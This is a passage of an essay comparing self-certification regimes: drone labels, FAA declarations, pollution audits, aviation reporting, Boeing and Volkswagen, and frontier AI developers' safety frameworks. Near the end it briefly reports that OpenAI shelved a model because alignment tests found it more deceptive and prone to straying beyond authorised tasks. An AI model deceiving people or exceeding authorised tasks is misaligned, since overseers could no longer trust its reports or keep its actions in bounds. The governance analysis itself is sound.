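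*A New Milestone for European Drone Standards* (2026), from the European standards organisation CEN-CENELEC, announced the main product standard, EN 4709-001, that same month. The standard covers classes C0 to C4 and sets out a test method and a pass mark for each requirement. But makers that follow it do not get a legal presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which had not happened at the time of the announcement.

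For more than two years, a C0 maker had to declare that its drone met requirements that often had no agreed test. This matters a lot for the requirement that the drone be "safely controllable", where necessary even after one of its systems fails, because two honest engineers could disagree about which failures to simulate and how much control the pilot must keep. It hardly matters for weight or speed, which anyone can measure.

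If a maker's technical file is inadequate, authorities can make the maker pay for a test by a laboratory they find acceptable. If the files for labelled drones are as poor as the ones authorities saw in 2015, they could require such tests for most of the market. But they may not use this power often. The national authorities' drone group generally meets three times a year, according to the European Commission's *Unmanned aircraft* page, and the Commission published its first guide to the regulation only in May 2026, almost seven years after the rules entered into force.

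### A C1 label that came too early

Holy Stone, a Chinese maker of consumer drones, sold its HS720E with a C1 label before any maker could show that a drone met the C1 requirements. The HS720E had no remote identification and could not load restricted zones, according to DroneXL's *Holy Stone drone with ‘C1 label’ doesn’t meet EU product requirements*. A German customer noticed both problems, complained on Amazon and returned the drone.

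A company representative replied that all its products complied with the law, but also that the external identification was "currently unavailable" and that this would not affect use. This amounted to defending the label while admitting that a required feature was missing. The representative may not have known what C1 meant, since the company also promised to pass the customer's comments to its development team for future batches.

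EASA responded in February 2022 with *Are drones with class identification label presently available on the EU market?*, a short answer warning that a class label "does not guarantee" compliance. It explained that no compliant C1, C2 or C3 drone could be on sale until at least March 2022 because the procedures for demonstrating conformity did not exist yet. The answer does not name Holy Stone, but DroneXL (2022) linked it to the case and described surveillance of the drone market as embryonic.

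A C1 maker was never allowed to declare conformity alone, so this was not strictly a failure of self-certification. But if nobody checks, a company can print the label without the required assessment by a notified body, as if the class were self-certified. Zoox at least had a legal theory for its disputed certification and had explained it to the regulator, whereas Holy Stone's representative offered the customer no argument that the missing features were unnecessary.

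EASA also told buyers to take their own steps to gain confidence that a drone complied. That was honest, given how little anyone had checked, but it defeats much of the purpose of a label, which is to spare buyers that work. EASA now publishes a list of drones whose makers have sent in a copy of their declaration. It says the list "does not presume compliance", and it removes any drone that a national authority finds to break the rules.

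### What the FAA asks for

In the United States, most drones must broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which gives the drone's identity and location and the position of its control station or take-off point. Police and the public can receive it. Unless a drone goes through full aircraft certification, its producer submits a declaration of compliance to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then accepts the declaration and lists it on its website.

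The FAA's *Declaration of Compliance Process for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2020) sets out what a drone's producer has to submit. The producer must give its name and contact details, the drone's make, model and serial numbers, the identifier of the approved radio equipment and the test method used. It must also declare that the drone meets the requirements, but it does not have to submit a test report. The FAA says it "will rely on the DOC" (the declaration) to ensure that the product complies.

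Producers have to follow a test method that the FAA has accepted, such as F3586-22, a standard from ASTM, with some additions by the agency. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft; Correction* (2023) includes a measured time limit of one second for data packets. Limits like this make Remote ID well suited to self-certification, because an outsider with the right receiver could check whether a drone meets them. When the agency corrected the method in November 2023, it let existing declarations stand without a new submission.

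The declaration also commits the producer to let the FAA inspect its premises, technical data and drones, and watch tests. The producer must arrange recurring independent audits and give the FAA the results if asked. If it learns of a defect that makes the drone noncompliant, it has 15 days to tell the FAA and the public.

On paper, this is stricter than the system for American cars, whose makers do not have to commission independent audits. But the guide does not say how often audits must take place or require anyone to publish them. A buyer who finds a drone on the FAA's list cannot tell from the guide whether an auditor has ever examined it.

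An error can be expensive for owners. If the FAA rescinds a declaration, the affected drones may fly only in special areas the agency recognises, unless someone makes them compliant, for instance by adding a broadcast module. The producer must notify registered owners, but the guide does not require it to compensate them.

### The DJI declaration that nobody admitted filing

On 19 January 2023, the FAA accepted a Remote ID declaration for the Mavic Pro Platinum, an old model from the Chinese drone maker DJI. On 16 February, DJI told the agency that the products listed in the declaration did not meet the Remote ID requirements and asked it to rescind its acceptance.

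DJI then looked into how the filing had happened. The employee named as the contact was no longer responsible for Remote ID certification at the time, and he said he had not submitted it. The FAA's *Notice of Rescission of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Remote Identification Declaration of Compliance* (2023) describes the application only as "appearing to be from DJI". The agency published the notice on 12 July, almost five months after DJI's message, and said it was still investigating.

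Someone at DJI may have filed the declaration by mistake under a former contact's name, or an outsider may have filed it. An outsider's motive isn't obvious, though a dealer with old stock would have had one. DroneXL (2023) raised the same question, and had already found it strange that such an old model, from a series launched in 2016, was among the first drones on the FAA's list.

According to the notice, the FAA "evaluated and accepted" the application in January, but the notice does not explain what the evaluation involved. The FAA evidently did not establish who had sent the form, and it probably did not test a drone or read a test report, since either would likely have shown that the product did not comply. That leaves a check that the form was complete and named an accepted test method. If acceptance meant only that, the FAA's list recorded what someone had claimed, and the word "accepted"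 gave readers too much confidence.

Under self-certification, regulators normally check declarations only lightly and rely on holding producers responsible for what they declare. But the FAA can hardly do that when a producer says it never filed the declaration.

DJI seems to have acted candidly. Within a month of acceptance, it told the FAA that a listing that could have helped it was wrong. The notice does not show when DJI first learned of the filing, so it is less clear how quickly the company acted after discovering the problem. The FAA based the rescission on DJI's statement that the products were noncompliant, the employee's denial and DJI's request, and cited no test of its own.

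### Later corrections

The FAA has since rescinded at least two more declarations, both under a separate scheme that lets drones meeting certain safety requirements fly over people without an individual waiver. Adding a parachute is one way to qualify. The parachute maker AVSS advertised in August 2024 that its customers could "buy and go" instead of waiting weeks or months for a waiver, according to sUAS News' *DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise and DJI Mavic 3 Thermal Approved for FAA* (2024).

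That same month, the FAA accepted an AVSS declaration for the same parachute on a related model, the Mavic 3 Multispectral. In April 2025 AVSS asked the agency to withdraw it. According to the FAA's *Notice of Rescission of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations Over People* (2025), the company no longer supported the combination and said the parachute was not compatible with that drone. The FAA concluded that the withdrawal would not affect any drones in use, because the two products did not fit together.

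That is reassuring about public safety, but it makes the original declaration harder to understand. The rules require whoever makes a declaration to show, by an accepted method, that the drone meets the requirements with the parachute attached. If the parachute was never compatible, AVSS is very unlikely to have tested the combination successfully. It may have assumed that results from related models would apply to this one, or a later change to either product may have caused the problem. The notice does not explain which of these happened, or how the FAA accepted the declaration.

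The FAA's second *Notice of Rescission of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations Over People* (2025), published the same day, is less troubling. It concerns an AVSS parachute for the Skydio X10, an American drone. AVSS withdrew that declaration too, and had sold none of the parachutes. The FAA published each notice more than five months after AVSS's request.

All three rescissions began when a company asked for one, and none of the notices mentions an FAA inspection or an independent audit. The agency may have corrected other declarations without rescinding them, since its guide gives producers time to fix a problem first. These cases are better evidence of companies' willingness to withdraw a declaration than of how many declarations are false. European authorities actively looked for failures, so their much longer list does not show that European drones are worse.

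False statements can also get past a regulator whose approval is compulsory. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment, added all foreign-made drones to its list of products that pose a security risk (FCC, 2026). New models on the list generally cannot get authorisation, so a company gains a great deal by claiming that its drone is American. On 11 August 2026 the FCC revoked its authorisations for a drone and a controller from Odyssey Robot after concluding that the company had made false statements about their production. The American firm named as the assembler denied any connection (McNabb, 2026, *FCC Revokes Drone Approvals After U.S. Assembler Denies Any Connection*).

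A regulator could have disproved both the DJI filing and Odyssey Robot's claim before approval without laboratory tests. In each case, the paperwork named someone who denied the role it gave them, and the regulator could have learned this by contacting them.

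## What predicted candid reporting

DJI told the FAA that a listing in its own favour was wrong, while Cruise left the central fact of a crash out of a form that asked for it. Six conditions might explain why some makers were more candid than others. Three concern how easily others can check the claim: whether it refers to a measurable standard, whether outsiders hold some of the data, and whether they are likely to test the product or recheck the statement. The other three concern the maker's incentives: whether it faces a penalty for a false or missing statement, whether it can escape punishment by owning up, and whether the claim is worth a lot of money.

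| Case | Measurable standard | Data held by others | Real chance of retesting | Penalty for false or missing statements | Protection for those who report | Commercial gain from the claim | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox's certification | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, not used | No | High | Told NHTSA its plans, but put an unqualified claim on the label |
| Voluntary safety reports | No | No | No | No | No | Some | 32 of 59 developers published nothing; others were often vague |
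| California disengagement reports | No | Rarely | No | Rarely used | No | High | Companies counted different events |
| Cruise's crash reports | Yes | Yes, a video | Yes | Yes | No | High | Filed on time, without the dragging |
| Tesla's crash reports | Yes | Partly | Some | Yes | No | High | More than 100 reports were potentially late |
| Waymo's mileage and crash data | Yes | Partly | Some | For crash reports | No | High | Published detailed, favourable data |
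| Babylon's symptom checker | No | No | Yes, by any user | Unclear | No | High | Conceded 20 errors after a doctor's tests, and called him a troll |
| Medical device harm reports | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | On paper | No | High | Filed 71% of reports on time |
| European drones, 2015 | Yes | No | Low | Withdrawal from sale | No | High | 40 of 79 drones failed the radio test |
| Holy Stone's C1 label | Mostly | No | Low | Unclear | No | High | Defended the label while a required feature was missing |
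| DJI's Remote ID declaration | Yes | Partly | Low | Loss of the listing | Some | Low | Told the FAA that the listing was wrong |

The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot is missing because it ended before any company could sell a product on the strength of its certification.

When nobody could measure a claim, makers mostly chose their own definitions or made only general statements. When the standard was measurable but products were rarely retested, as with European drones, about half the products failed. Both results are consistent with makers taking more care over claims that someone will check. But they are also consistent with makers being about equally careless everywhere, if only the measurable claims could be shown to be false.

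Two of the conditions hardly vary. Almost every claim was worth money, and almost no maker could reduce its punishment by admitting a problem, so we can't tell from these cases whether either condition matters. Cruise's case counts against the other four, because all of them were present and it still filed an incomplete report. Waymo and DJI were the most forthcoming companies in the table, and both had little to lose by being candid, since Waymo's figures were flattering and DJI gave up only a listing for an old drone.

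Eleven cases are far too few to separate the effects of six conditions, which have 64 possible combinations even if each is either present or absent. Anyone rating the cases also knows how they ended, which makes it easy to find a missing condition wherever a company behaved badly. Better evidence has to come from studies that follow many companies, ideally ones that deliberately change a condition.

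### An experiment on who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a different arrangement for two years.

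Under the new arrangement, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer controlled the auditor's pay. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these "backchecks" also earned more.

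Plants outside the new arrangement reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Auditors working under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but backchecks of the same plants put the figure at 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Inventing a reading just under the limit costs less than taking a real one, and such a reading attracts little attention.

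Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants inside and outside the reform at the same time. They reported more truthfully for the plants in the reform, where the client no longer chose or paid them and someone checked their work, so better auditors don't explain the result.

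The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report carried the most risk for those plants.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every treated plant got the whole package. The parts probably depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors gain from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. If nobody checks, a well-paid auditor can take a bribe as well as the fee. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from comparing the two years, and other things could have changed between them.

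The reform also had no clear effect on how many plants submitted audits. In the first year, 70% of treated plants submitted one, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year the figures were 70% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The plants that submitted nothing may have included some of the worst polluters, and more honest auditing could not reveal their pollution.

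Success was more likely in Gujarat partly because pollution is easy to measure twice and the regulator was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Still, the conflict of interest is the same as when a medical software company pays its notified body, and no comparable experiment has tested whether notified bodies are any more reliable.

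### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry tried a system with almost no outside checking. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion of the whole industry fell. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

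One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox used the federal inventory of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

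Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. When the researchers compared each company with its own record before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relies only on the few companies whose membership changed during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the program didn't speed up improvement, and weak evidence that it slowed it.

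The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme shielded its members from pressure and directed it at everyone else.

A serious weakness of the study is that companies reported their own emissions. If members counted their releases more carefully than other firms did, they would appear to pollute more even if they didn't, much as Becton Dickinson's search of old service records made it look less punctual. King and Lenox acknowledge this possibility. More careful counting could explain why members looked worse at the start. It might also explain some of their slower progress, if they had already made the easy cuts.

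They proposed sanctions from "informed outsiders" as a remedy. Andrew King has since argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, which allowed researchers to test the idea.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study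 could have missed a modest benefit.

Certification in the chemical industry probably failed to do what the Gujarat reform did because it was a much weaker check. The company normally hires the auditors, who examine its management system but don't remeasure its emissions. The FDA's pilot had a similar flaw, because a good appraisal of a company gave little information about any particular product. The chemical industry's programme has kept its audits, and the American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, counts about 1,200 member facilities that undergo them.

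Nuclear power is the usual counterexample. American operators set up their own safety institute, and King and Lenox cite research crediting it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Twice the institute gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The institute also had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) reviewed nuclear power and aviation and judged that industry consortia had been key to safety in both. But both industries had strong regulators, so these cases can't show that a consortium would work without one.

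In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to police themselves. They looked at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made such a promise. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor compliance record.

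Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, summarises the finding as regulators' "watchful eyes" counting for more than "their shaking fists". Penalties may still be useful, because regulators probably threaten the facilities they trust least, and those facilities might have broken their promises anyway. Being watched also matters partly because the watcher can punish. Short adds that activists can provide surveillance too. Outsiders did so when David Watkins tested Babylon's chatbot and when San Francisco officials noticed what Cruise's car had done.

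### When it pays to report

Economists have a simple way to describe the decision a company faces when it discovers its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some offenders. Let r be what the company pays if it reports, p the chance that the authority finds the violation anyway, and F what the company pays if caught. A company that cares only about its expected costs reports when

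r < p × F.

An authority can therefore get companies to report by setting r slightly below p × F, and it gives up very little deterrence. The gain a company must expect before it breaks the rule falls only from p × F to r, which is almost the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits. The authority saves the effort of catching companies that come forward, and those companies swap an uncertain punishment for a certain one, which benefits any that dislike risk.

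Suppose a company finds a dangerous fault that it can repair quietly. If it reports the fault, it will pay a $500,000 fine and lose $1.5 million in sales from the bad publicity, so r is $2 million. If it hides the fault and someone finds out, it will lose $10 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding costs $1 million on average, so the company stays silent.

Waiving the fine alone would not get the company to report, because reporting would still cost $1.5 million, compared with an average of $1 million for hiding. Most of the cost the company expects from reporting comes from its customers' reaction, which the regulator can't waive. Raising the chance of discovery to 25% would work, because hiding would then cost $2.5 million on average, more than the full $2 million cost of reporting. So would raising the cost of being caught above $20 million while leaving the chance at 10%. Combining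 leniency with more checking would reduce the amount of checking needed, because without the fine, any chance of discovery above 15% is enough.

The model also shows the danger of waiving all penalties for companies that confess. If skipping a safety test saves $800,000 and hiding the omission costs $1 million on average, the company runs the test. But if confessing costs nothing, it can skip the test, confess and keep the savings.

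The model treats a company as one person who knows everything, whereas in a real company knowledge is divided among many people. It predicts that Cruise would have reported the dragging, because officials already had the full video and discovery was almost certain. But the paralegal who drafted Cruise's report did not know about the dragging. A bigger fine would have helped only if it had led Cruise to organise its reporting better.

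The model also assumes that the company already knows about the violation. Where a company must report a crash only once it has notice of it, as with Tesla, a higher penalty for hiding known crashes also gives the company more reason not to look for others. A regulator can limit this effect by penalising poor monitoring as well as failure to report.

### Do companies that confess behave better?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a similar scheme since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid most of the penalty, although the EPA may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

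Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether companies that reported their own violations were really policing themselves or just seeking goodwill. Regulators evidently trusted these companies, because they shifted enforcement away from them. On average, that trust seems to have been justified. Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

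In the 2008 working-paper version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that abnormal events releasing toxic pollution declined at facilities with clean past records, but no such evidence at facilities with worse ones. Self-reporting was therefore a useful signal mainly when it came from companies that a regulator already had some reason to trust.

Companies chose whether to disclose, so the study can't establish that disclosure caused the improvement. A new plant manager might both disclose old violations and fix the equipment. This may not matter much to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, because a disclosure is informative either way. But if companies learn that disclosing brings fewer inspections, some will disclose a trivial paperwork violation to keep inspectors away from a serious one. Disclosure would then become a less reliable signal the more regulators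 used it.

### Limited immunity for pilots

American aviation goes further than reduced fines by shielding individuals who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning on to TWA's.

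The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over receiving the reports the following year, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it shares its findings. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

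Filing within ten days also protects a pilot from a fine or a suspended licence if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, though the agency can still record the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation on another occasion in the previous five years.

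These limits address the problem in the model. Immunity does not cover deliberate violations, so a pilot who plans to break a rule can't count on it. But a pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude by mistake has little to lose by reporting and gains some protection from penalties. The system is especially useful for near misses that nobody else saw, because they are so unlikely to be discovered that no realistic penalty would persuade anyone to report them.

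NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so protection does produce a lot of reporting. It is harder to say how complete the reporting is, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots make. Some pilots file mainly to protect themselves from penalties, which gives them more reason to report violations that a radar operator may have noticed than ones nobody saw. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so much else has changed that it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

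The immunity also belongs to individuals, who usually have much less to gain from silence than a company does. A separate FAA programme lets airlines and manufacturers avoid civil penalties when they disclose and fix their own violations, but they can still lose customers or be sued. For vehicles, Congress has instead let NHTSA pay whistleblowers part of the penalty it collects from a carmaker. In 2021, NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. Such rewards make a problem more likely to be discovered, rather than making it safer to admit as immunity does. The two approaches can work against each other if employees delay reporting a problem until it is large enough to earn a reward.

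### Does outside approval do better?

Manufacturers can also be less than candid when an authority must approve the product first, the obvious alternative to self-certification. The Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars both had such approval, and in both cases the manufacturer deceived the authority.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to authorised Boeing employees. The aircraft's new MCAS software could automatically push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

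Delegation was part of the problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, described in a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. In 2017, Boeing learned that a warning light meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. It planned to fix the light in a later update, and the FAA found out only after the first crash.

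But prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA on a decision that the agency had kept for itself. An FAA group determined how much training pilots would need to move from the older 737 to the MAX. Boeing had designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to ordinary low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about this change. The group then approved the training without knowing how the software worked, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

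Boeing had a lot to gain from avoiding simulator training for the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training was required. Boeing's settlement came to more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. A jury later acquitted the one Boeing pilot who stood trial, so the company's admission is stronger evidence about Boeing than about him.

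Taking certification work back from Boeing's staff would not by itself have exposed the change to MCAS, because the FAA's own experts also relied on what the company told them. In 2020, Congress addressed both problems by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and giving the FAA a say over which company employees could act on its behalf.

Volkswagen deceived regulators even though they relied on test results and not only on the company's word. American emission rules, unlike the safety standards, require an EPA certificate for each new model, and in Europe national authorities grant type approval. Both systems used laboratory tests in which the car follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted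 amount of nitrogen oxides.

Regulators learned this from an outside study rather than their own tests. In the study, which cost less than $100,000, engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid for the work and had expected it to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the American emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within it.

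Objective, repeatable tests have an important weakness, which is that manufacturers can prepare for them. Volkswagen knew exactly what the emissions test would be, so it could build a car that passed while still breaking the emissions rule. Changing the test conditions makes cheating much harder, but it also gives the manufacturer more room to dispute a failure. Volkswagen disputed its failures with false technical explanations for more than a year, and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem.

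The EPA and California's regulator ended the dispute by refusing to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results, and it confessed in September 2015. NHTSA had no comparable approval to withhold from Zoox, which may be one reason their dispute lasted so long. Requiring prior approval gave the regulators strong leverage over Volkswagen once they had independent evidence, but it did not prevent the fraud, since the company had been selling fraudulently approved cars in the United States for about six years.

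Both cases show that an authority can depend on the maker's information as much after taking over the decision as it did before. They can't settle whether outside approval works better on average, because both are famous for going badly wrong. On a smaller scale, the FCC also relied on false statements about who had assembled Odyssey Robot's drone when it authorised it.

### Which predictors have causal evidence

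Only the Gujarat package has strong causal evidence behind it. Reports became more truthful because companies no longer chose or paid their auditors and the auditors' work was checked. It is reasonable to expect similar results wherever outsiders can repeat the measurement and a regulator acts on it. Nobody has shown that the package works for claims that are hard to measure, such as how well a car drives itself.

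In both groups of plants in the experiment, the standard was an emission limit, which is about as measurable as a standard can be, and dishonest auditors could by law lose their licences. Auditors under the old arrangement still falsified more than a quarter of their readings, so a measurable standard and a severe penalty on paper were not enough without a real chance that someone would repeat the measurement. Both may still be necessary, since a backcheck needs something to measure and auditors need a reason to fear being caught.

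The evidence for frequent inspection is weaker. Short and Toffel's finding covers many facilities over a decade, but regulators don't pick which facilities to inspect at random. The null results for Responsible Care's certification are similar in quality, and they count against assuming that any outside auditor is good enough. If a company hires an auditor to review its procedures and nobody repeats the work, the audit should get little credit until someone shows that such audits change behaviour.

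Immunity is sound in theory and has a long history in aviation, but no study of it has a good comparison group. The case for having outsiders hold the data rests on examples. Cruise's video, Watkins's tests and the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars all exposed something the company had not volunteered. These examples are better evidence about detection than about candour, since the risk of being caught by an outsider did not by itself make any of these companies candid. Commercial gain fits the Boeing case well, but it was also present in nearly every other case, including Waymo's.

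A company's past record, by contrast, can be useful to a regulator even if it doesn't cause candid reporting. Toffel and Short's earlier results suggest trusting a self-reported violation more when the company has a clean record. That helps in an old industry with years of inspections on file, but much less with a new technology, where a company may have a clean record only because nobody has checked its work yet.

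## Frontier AI safety frameworks as self-certification

Frontier AI developers certify themselves more completely than carmakers or drone makers do. A carmaker declares that a vehicle meets standards that NHTSA wrote. An AI developer writes its own standard and can change it later. It also chooses the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model.

### From capability threshold to release decision

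Most safety frameworks follow the same steps. The developer picks a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would pose a serious risk. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model reaches that level, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Someone in the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

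OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models as High or Critical in three areas, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership decides. OpenAI can still release a model rated Critical. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and released it in September 2026. The release therefore depended on OpenAI's view of its own safeguards, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

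Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests for these levels, then makes a broader assessment in which it explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to its website, it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, calls it an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

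Anthropic's original 2023 policy was closer to a product standard. It paired capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not implement them in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is organised more like a disclosure policy. It opens with recommendations for the industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for the company's Risk Reports, including what the company may redact and how it selects outside reviewers.

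### Rewriting the standard

Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and another five between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has published at least four versions of its framework since May 2024. Developers have good reasons to revise, because a test that was demanding two years ago may reveal nothing about a current model. But product makers can't revise the rules they certify against. Zoox could not delete the federal requirement for a brake pedal, and eventually had to ask for an exemption. An AI developer with the same problem could remove the requirement by publishing a new version of its framework.

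Some safeguards in OpenAI's framework depend on what competitors do. According to Fortune (2025), the company said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made the most controversial revision on 24 February 2026. Its original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as PC Gamer recounts. The new version dropped that commitment. One executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite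 as making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision to drop its pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

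Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence doesn't explain the later withdrawal. Either way, the decision shows that a developer can withdraw a central safety commitment when keeping it looks too burdensome. Other developers have made similar promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies. The list still includes Anthropic, so it probably predates the rewrite.

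Dropping the commitment to pause could make Anthropic's reporting more candid. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold could lose months of sales if it finds that its model has crossed that threshold, so its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model falls just short. Auditors in Gujarat similarly reported an implausible number of readings just under the pollution limit. A company that has promised only to describe the risk has less to lose from describing it accurately. This is speculative, though, and the commitment to pause was valuable if Anthropic would have kept to it.

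### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

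This is good evidence that internal standards can constrain a company's decisions, because a company that only wanted the paperwork would have found a way to pass the model. OpenAI instead gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, and there is no sign that a regulator asked it to.

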